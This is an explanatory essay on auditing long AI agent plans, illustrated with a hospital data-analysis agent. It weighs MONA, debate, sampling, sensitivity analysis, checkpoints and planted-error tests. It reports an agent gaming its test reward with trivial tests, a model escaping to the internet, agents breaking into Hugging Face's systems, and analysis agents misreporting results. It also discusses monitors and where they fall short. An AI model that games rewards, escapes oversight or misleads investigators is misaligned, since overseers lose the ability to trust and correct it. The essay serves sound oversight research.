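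Training a model to make its solutions easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
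| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

The translator's argument may not include the solver's reasons, which is a larger problem for an auditor. This is harmless in mathematics, where a valid argument for the right answer is enough. But at step 212, a translator might give a textbook justification for deleting incomplete records when the agent had relied on a guess that the gaps were clerical. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, and the answer to the hospital's question isn't known.

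### Rewarding only steps an overseer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address a different danger of long plans, which is that an agent may learn a strategy whose individual steps look harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn to do something odd at step 212 because it leads to a high score at step 871, even if no person understands the connection. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit:

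- Ordinary training maximises the reward now plus the expected later rewards.
- MONA maximises the reward now plus the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. It must not depend on what the action led to, because the agent could then learn to exploit the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

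In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it hadn't written. With MONA, the agent's measured score was lower but its programs were much better, and nobody had to detect the trick to prevent it.

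An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that people fail to recognise. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand. Because of this limitation, and because they considered the dangers of early 2025 models limited, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for those models. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, and their longer experiments took place in a simple grid world.

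MONA would help the hospital if training had taught the agent to drop inconvenient patients because positive findings earned more reward. It wouldn't have prevented the deletion in this case, because the agent mistook the gaps for clerical errors, and an overseer who made the same mistake would have approved it.

### Faults in one step and faults in the combination

Splitting suits some disputes about the hospital plan much better than others.

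| Possible fault | What the judge has to settle | Does it come down to one step? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent miscalculated a rate | One sum | Yes |
| The agent matched laboratory results to the wrong patients | One comparison of two tables | Yes |
| The deletion at step 212 biased the result | Whether the gaps had anything to do with how sick the patients were | Yes, if a debater suspects it |
| Several small exclusions added up to a large bias | Their total effect | No |
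| The agent tried 20 analyses and reported the best one | How it chose what to report | No |

The deletion is a borderline case. It occurs at a single step, and a nurse could settle a dispute about it in five minutes, but a debater has to raise it first. Two copies of a model that both treat blank fields as a clerical matter might never disagree about it. Debate gives Bob a reason to look for the fault, but he may not know enough about the wards to recognize it.

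In the last two rows, no step needs to be wrong. If the agent had made eleven exclusions instead of one, and each moved the difference between the groups by 0.4 percentage points, a judge who saw them one at a time could reasonably pass every one. Together they would produce the whole false effect of 4.4 points. Similarly, if the treatment does nothing and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A report that included only that analysis and left out the other 19 would be misleading even if all 20 were flawless. Li and colleagues mention that an AI researcher might break the unstated rule against this kind of selection.

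Halving fails here because both halves of a plan can be right when the whole is wrong. This can happen when the summary at the midpoint leaves out how many analyses the agent has already tried or how many patients it has already excluded. A calculation can be checked in halves because the intermediate result after step 500 contains everything the second half needs.

Debaters can sometimes fix this by making the combination a claim of its own. Barnes and Christiano let them dispute whether a set of true claims supports the conclusion. Bob could then say that the exclusions moved the result by 4.4 points in total, which the judge could check with one calculation. Bob could also ask for a count of the analyses. Debate can also expose two steps that conflict. If the hospital's reorganisation plan ends the lease on a clinic at step 300 and sends patients to the same building at step 700, Bob can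 show the conflict by putting the two steps side by side, but he first has to find them among nearly half a million possible pairs.

Splitting can therefore let a person judge a long plan when three conditions hold: the plan is sound if all its parts are, the judge can check the disputed part against something outside the debate, and either a debater can find the fault or the argument is sturdy enough for random checks. Many calculations, data transfers and software changes meet these conditions, and for them the fifth premise is too pessimistic.

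The premise is much harder to justify when a plan's merit depends on how its decisions combine. In the outpatient reorganisation, moving staff may be sensible only if the new transport service runs on time, and the service may be affordable only if the hospital gives up the lease. Shorter opening hours at one clinic may be harmless unless another clinic closes in the same month. A judge could approve each decision by assuming that the others will work, and no single dispute would require them to assess the whole plan.

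## How to audit plans of increasing length

No method described so far makes every long plan safe to approve, but the hospital still has to decide how its reviewers should use their hours. The simplest option is for them to read a random sample of the steps.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, *m* of them are bad, and the auditor reads *k* steps at random. The chance of reading at least one bad step is

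1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad step. An auditor who reads 50 steps of a 1,000-step plan has a 5% chance of finding the bad step if there is only one, and about a 40% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

These figures assume the auditor recognises every bad step they read, but people in the coding experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects. At that rate, the 5% falls to 2%, and to 0.2% in a plan of 10,000 steps with one bad step.

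Random samples are much better for measuring how common a fault is, because the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on how many steps the auditor reads and hardly at all on the plan's length. Suppose that in 3 of the 50 sampled steps the agent changed patient data without recording a reason. The true rate is then probably between 1% and 17%. Even the low end means about a dozen unexplained changes in a 1,000-step plan, which is a good reason to send the work back.

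### Choosing steps by their consequences

To find a rare but serious fault, an auditor has to choose deliberately which steps to check. The choice should depend on how much of the result would change if a step were wrong, and on whether anyone could undo the step. A mistake in a draft letter to patients matters less than the same mistake in a letter the agent has already sent.

For the hospital study, software could list every command that removed patients, joined two tables, defined what counts as a readmission or chose a statistical method. Suppose the list has 60 steps and an 80% chance of including the faulty one. An auditor who instead read 60 steps chosen at random would have a 6% chance of reading the faulty step.

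Software can also rank the list by reversing one choice at a time, rerunning the analysis and recording how far the result moves. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Keeping the incomplete records at step 212 would reduce the reported effect from 4.4 percentage points to zero, so the decision to delete them would go to the top of the list even if nobody had suspected the missing data. The ranking takes computing time but very little of the reviewers' time.

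Reversing choices one at a time could miss eleven small exclusions that each move the result by 0.4 points, so the software should also reverse all the exclusions together. The method requires the hospital to keep the deleted records and be able to rerun the analysis. In the plan to reorganise the outpatient clinics, the software can't reverse the end of a lease to see what would have happened otherwise.

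### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

The hospital needs to review actions like ending a lease before they happen. An approval checkpoint makes the harness hold an action until a person approves it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these checkpoints as a way to control how much an agent can decide and do independently.

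The hospital study needs one checkpoint, before anyone changes a treatment because of the report. The reorganisation needs at least three, one each before the agent ends the lease, signs the transport contract and writes to patients. If the agent asks only "End the lease?", a manager has almost nothing to judge. The request should list the earlier decisions that make ending the lease sensible, the assumptions nobody has checked, and what it would cost to find another building if the plan failed. The manager can then ask whether the transport service will be running by the time the clinic closes.

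OpenAI has found that approving actions one at a time isn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that could work for very long periods. Some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually but led to outcomes that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

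OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no counts and the situations came from the same period of use that had prompted the safeguards. Another limitation is that the monitor checks whether an agent is bypassing a user's constraints or a safety boundary, and the hospital agent did neither when it deleted the records.

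The main drawback of checkpoints is delay. If each request waits a day for the right manager, three checkpoints add three days to the reorganisation. Waiting that long is reasonable if it prevents a bad lease decision, but it would be absurd before deleting a temporary file.

### Limits on unreviewed work

An organisation can also cap how much an agent does before someone reviews its work. If the hospital had reviewed its study every 100 steps and the reviewer had recognised the bad deletion, the agent would have wasted 88 steps after step 212. If the only review had come at the end, it would have wasted 788.

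Frequent reviews waste less of the agent's work but take more of the reviewers' time. Let *c* be the cost of one review, λ the chance of a serious fault at each step, *w* the cost of redoing one step, and *L* the number of steps between reviews. On average, a fault occurs halfway between two reviews, so the cost per step is roughly

*c*/*L* + λ*wL*/2

This is lowest when

*L* = √(2*c*/λ*w*)

If a review takes an hour, one step in 1,000 has a serious fault, and redoing a step takes two minutes, the interval between reviews, *L*, is about 245 steps. The formula doesn't include the length of the plan, so a plan ten times longer needs ten times as many reviews at the same interval.

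The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fault and that the agent can redo the work. It also doesn't account for connections between distant steps. If reviewers see only the latest 245 steps, they will read the deletion in one review and the false result in another. Each review should therefore include the list of consequential choices since the start. In the survey of agents in production, most systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so caps are practical. The survey didn't measure whether they catch faults.

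Reviewers' time is another limit. Suppose six agents each make five consequential choices an hour, and one reviewer needs five minutes to check each choice. In an eight-hour day, the agents make 240 choices and the reviewer checks 96, leaving 144 waiting. The hospital could run only two agents, hire two more reviewers, or have the harness pause the agents when the queue gets too long. Otherwise, the reviewer must fall behind or rush. According to Reid and colleagues, one risk of systems with many agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

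Dealing with an alarm can take hours, even when it is raised promptly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety policy, describes how an agent in training gained limited internet access in September. A monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to work out whether to give that order.

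### Planting errors to test the reviewers

None of these measures helps if reviewers don't notice errors. An organisation can test whether they do by planting some. The hospital could take old analyses whose correct results it knows, introduce 20 faults into copies, and mix the copies with reviewers' normal work. Airports similarly test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

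If the reviewers find 6 of the 20 faults, their detection rate is about 30%, with a plausible range of 12% to 54%. The hospital can use this rate to estimate how many real faults remain in a new plan. If the same reviewers find three, the plan probably had about ten (3/0.3), so about seven remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be badly wrong. In the coding experiment, some silent defects were much harder to spot than others. The hospital should therefore plant several kinds of fault, including faulty choices that look conventional, and report a separate rate for each.

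Planted errors may also train reviewers if the hospital tells them what they missed. The programmers in the coding experiment did better once they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

The method takes experts' time, because a convincing fault is hard to invent, and it takes reviewers away from real plans. Someone might also use a sabotaged analysis by mistake, so the hospital should plant errors only in copies and keep a register of them.

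### Forty hours on a plan, then on one ten times longer

Suppose the hospital has 40 reviewer-hours for its 1,000-step study. Software has listed 60 consequential choices, and the run includes 12 handovers, points where a sub-agent returned its work or a compaction replaced the history. The table shows one way to divide the hours and what they would cover in a 10,000-step plan with ten times as many choices and handovers.

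| Activity | Hours | Covered in 1,000 steps | Covered in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the question and the required checks before the run | 4 | All | All |
| Review consequential choices, at 15 minutes each | 15 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 600 |
| Compare handovers with the full record, at 20 minutes each | 4 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 120 |
| Recalculate the main result from the original records | 6 | All | All |
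| Read random steps, at 6 minutes each | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Review copies with planted errors | 3 | Same test | Same test |
| Follow up doubts with the wards or a specialist | 3 | As needed | As needed |

In the shorter plan, a reviewer is certain to read step 212 and has 15 minutes to ask who the 200 patients were. The recalculation gives reviewers a second chance to catch the error, because a reviewer who starts from all 2,000 patients will find a readmission rate of 20% in both groups.

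Some of these activities take no longer when the plan grows. A random sample of 50 steps estimates the rate of a common fault about as accurately in a plan of 10,000 steps as in one of 1,000, and the hospital can still recalculate the main result as long as the study has only one. But the reviewers can now read only 60 of the 600 consequential choices. If they pick those at random, their chance of reading the bad deletion falls from 100% to 10%. Covering all 600 choices and 120 handovers would lengthen the audit from 40 hours to 211.

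The hospital could improve on a 10% chance by running a sensitivity analysis on all 600 choices and spending the 15 hours on the 60 that change the result most. The analysis would take 50 machine-hours, at five minutes of computing per choice. The hospital could also have the agent divide the project into ten smaller studies, each with a result that reviewers can check before the next study uses it. This would stop an early error from spreading, but reviewers would have to recalculate ten results instead of one.

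If neither approach is possible, the reviewers should sign off only on what they checked. They could state that they checked the main result and 60 of the 600 choices, and that nobody has reviewed the rest. A manager may decide that this is enough for a pilot on one ward but not for a change across the hospital.

### When review costs more than it saves

One objection is that all this checking removes the reason for using an agent. Recent models can complete some tasks that would take a person about a working week. If the hospital spends 40 hours auditing such a task, it has saved no time, and its staff might have understood the work better if they had done it themselves. If the hospital speeds up approvals to save time, people start approving requests without reading them.

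The first part of the objection is right about small tasks. Forty hours of review makes sense for a study that would take an analyst 400 hours and could affect thousands of patients, but not for a week's work on a seating plan. When mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed, as with the referral letters, the hospital can let the agent work and check only its record.

Managers approve requests as a matter of routine partly because they are asked too often. A manager who gives 200 requests ten seconds each takes 33 minutes and learns very little. Giving five requests an hour each takes much longer, but the manager has time to question the reasons. OpenAI started with deliberately conservative safeguards for its long-running model, then tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This seems sensible as long as someone measures what the safeguards miss as a result.

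An organisation can test whether a checkpoint has become a formality by adding some requests that a careful manager should refuse. If managers approve nearly all of them, the checkpoint provides false reassurance, and the organisation should either redesign it or remove it and stop claiming that a person oversees those actions.

These replies don't hold for every plan. In the outpatient reorganisation, many decisions depend on each other and several are hard to undo, so a proper review might cost more than the agent saves. If so, the hospital would do better to have its managers make the plan and use agents for parts of it, such as forecasting demand or comparing transport contracts.

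### What investigators found when they arrived afterwards

If something goes wrong despite these measures, investigators have to rely on what the organisation kept. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems shows how hard an audit can be at that stage, even with a cooperative developer. METR was unusually open about the limits of its work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

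Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader set for the third visit brought the total to about 1,300, all with the models' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They couldn't run the main model or directly access data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more data.

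Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, reading them all would take about 65,000 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but says a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

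Several things remained uncertain:

- The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant agent activity, because many transcripts had gaps and some appeared to end early.
- They had to reconstruct the approximate times of individual actions, because the transcripts didn't include them.
- They saw no sign that agents had successfully altered their transcripts after the fact, but couldn't rule it out.
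- They couldn't rule out that the model doing the analysis had misled them.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises letting the company under investigation choose the investigators and decide what they saw. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when the team had much more complete data. OpenAI provided that data voluntarily, and METR praises its openness. But the original agreement was for only two days, and stopping then would have produced a much less accurate account.

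Better records would have removed some of these uncertainties. For a long plan, an organisation should keep the time of every action, the raw reasoning where it is available, the full logs of sub-agents, the history before each compaction and copies of any data the agent deleted. It should store all this where the agent can't change it. Text takes so little space that the 13-million-token research run, at about four bytes a token, would fit in roughly 52 megabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the hospital's logs would contain patients' details. The hospital would have to restrict who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

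A hospital that uses a hosted model can't save the raw reasoning, but it could negotiate a contract that requires the developer to keep it and to show it to an independent investigator after a serious failure. The contract should also require the developer to keep the model. Henry thinks it isn't feasible to store everything a model computes, but a developer with the same model and the exact text can recompute the activations later. He also notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91 pages.

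Monitoring the agents as they worked would probably have helped more than any record. OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running then, but Henry quotes the company's report on the incident, which concluded that this monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the breach.

### What current oversight depends on

The UK AI Security Institute's report "Loss of Oversight", by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, examined how oversight might fail. It dates from May 2026, two months before the incident. According to the Institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They looked at four sources of evidence: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions and its communication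 with other systems.

The researchers concluded that existing methods largely worked for the systems of the time because models reasoned in text, had limited ability to game tests and used internal representations that people could partly interpret. They cautioned that these conditions might not last and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Several could happen at once, and some losses could go unnoticed because nobody routinely measures the properties involved. The estimate that GPT-6 Astra can solve 40-minute problems without writing anything down came only half a year later.

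The experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, including whether models that reason without text will replace today's models, whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and whether a model trained to be honest in its reasoning will stay that way in real use.

Another dispute was whether people can prevent harm by watching what a system does and blocking, undoing or rerunning suspicious actions. If they can, the loss of readable reasoning matters much less. This might work for the database deletion that Kirgis and colleagues describe, because the action itself is alarming, but it wouldn't work for the hospital's deletion, which looked like ordinary data cleaning.

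In a personal comment, Taylor describes current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". He thinks people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but that problems the model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find. The hospital agent believed the gaps were clerical, so its error is the kind that is harder to find.

The researchers' main recommendations are for developers:

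- Use several kinds of oversight, so that a gap in one is less likely to be fatal.
- Measure the properties that oversight depends on, and forecast whether they will last.
- State which of these properties each safety claim relies on.
- Keep some of the most informative evidence out of training, so that models don't learn to satisfy the people or programs that read it.
- Preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and keep logs that let investigators reproduce worrying behaviour.

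Taylor and colleagues note that these are their own judgements and that not all the experts endorse them. The recommendation to state which properties a safety claim relies on would take very little effort to follow and would be useful for single plans as well as for models. When the hospital approves an agent for data analysis, it could record that the approval assumes the agent explains its exclusions in readable text, that the log contains every command, and that reviewers catch at least half of planted errors. The hospital would then know which tests to repeat when the developer releases a new model. Without such a record, it could keep relying on an approval whose assumptions were no longer true.

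### Developers

Responsibility for these measures should depend on who can carry them out. Only the developer of a hosted model can access its raw reasoning and internal activity or decide whether to keep an old version, so developers should have to preserve this evidence, measure how monitorable their models are and publish the results.

OpenAI has adopted some of these duties voluntarily. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational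 north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

The policy that followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company also tests how easy a model is to monitor during training and before release. Staff who use its coding agent must by default turn on a feature that flags risky actions for the user to decide on.

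This is a serious policy, but it concerns models rather than plans, so a model could pass every review and still delete the wrong 200 records. Readers of a safety case also have to trust the company that wrote it unless outsiders can test its claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the policy, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. OpenAI's protocols for them cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which addresses part of Jackson and Ford's criticism, although OpenAI still chose the assessors.

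A developer that accepts strict rules alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) proposed safety standards that all leading developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. But the proposal doesn't say how easy a model must be to monitor or how a developer would prove it, and a shared rule will mean little until someone settles both.

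### Deployers

The hospital is the deployer because it decides to use the agent. Its staff know the wards, choose the agent's permissions and decide what to do with its output. The developer can't know that one ward's laboratory results never reach the main system. The hospital should therefore be responsible for choosing which steps people review, setting checkpoints, employing enough qualified reviewers and testing whether they find planted errors.

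The hospital controls only its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the hospital owns every agent in its reorganisation, it can pause all of them and read all their logs. If its agent negotiates with a transport company's agent, the hospital can pause only its own agent, so it should agree with the company beforehand on what each will log and who can stop the negotiation. In an open environment such as the internet, there may be nobody with whom the hospital can make that agreement.

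### The law

The European Union's AI Act already makes some of these measures legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

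These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed amendments in 2026 that postpone the date to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postpone the duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The readmission study probably belongs to neither group, so the hospital could run it without meeting any of these requirements.

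The articles also apply equally to plans of ten steps and 10,000 steps. A log that records the delete command at step 212 might satisfy Article 12 without giving a reason for the command. Article 14 is closer to what an auditor needs, because it requires that people can interpret the system's output. A regulator could make this requirement more precise for long plans by asking deployers to show how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

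The Act's extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models depend on how much computation went into training them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that measuring training computation is no longer enough, because developers can make a model more capable after training by giving it tools or more time to reason. The paper reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI while people are using it. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, so a law could feasibly require some of them. But this assumes that the deployer cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that doesn't.

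*Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 Lawfare article by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of scrutability. In the hospital plan, if patients suffer because of the false result, a court may have to decide whether the developer sold a careless agent, the analyst gave it bad instructions or the manager should have questioned the report. Without an explanation of why the agent dropped the records, the manager who signed is the easiest person to blame.

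Strict liability is one possible answer. The developer or the hospital would pay for the harm whether or not anyone proved that it was careless. This would compensate patients and give both organisations a reason to prevent errors, even if the agent's reasoning was opaque. But neither the court nor the hospital would learn which assumption had failed, and the next study could make the same assumption. The law should therefore also require organisations to keep the evidence. It should give independent investigators a right to examine that evidence after a serious failure, so that they don't depend on an invitation from the company, as METR did when it examined OpenAI's transcripts.
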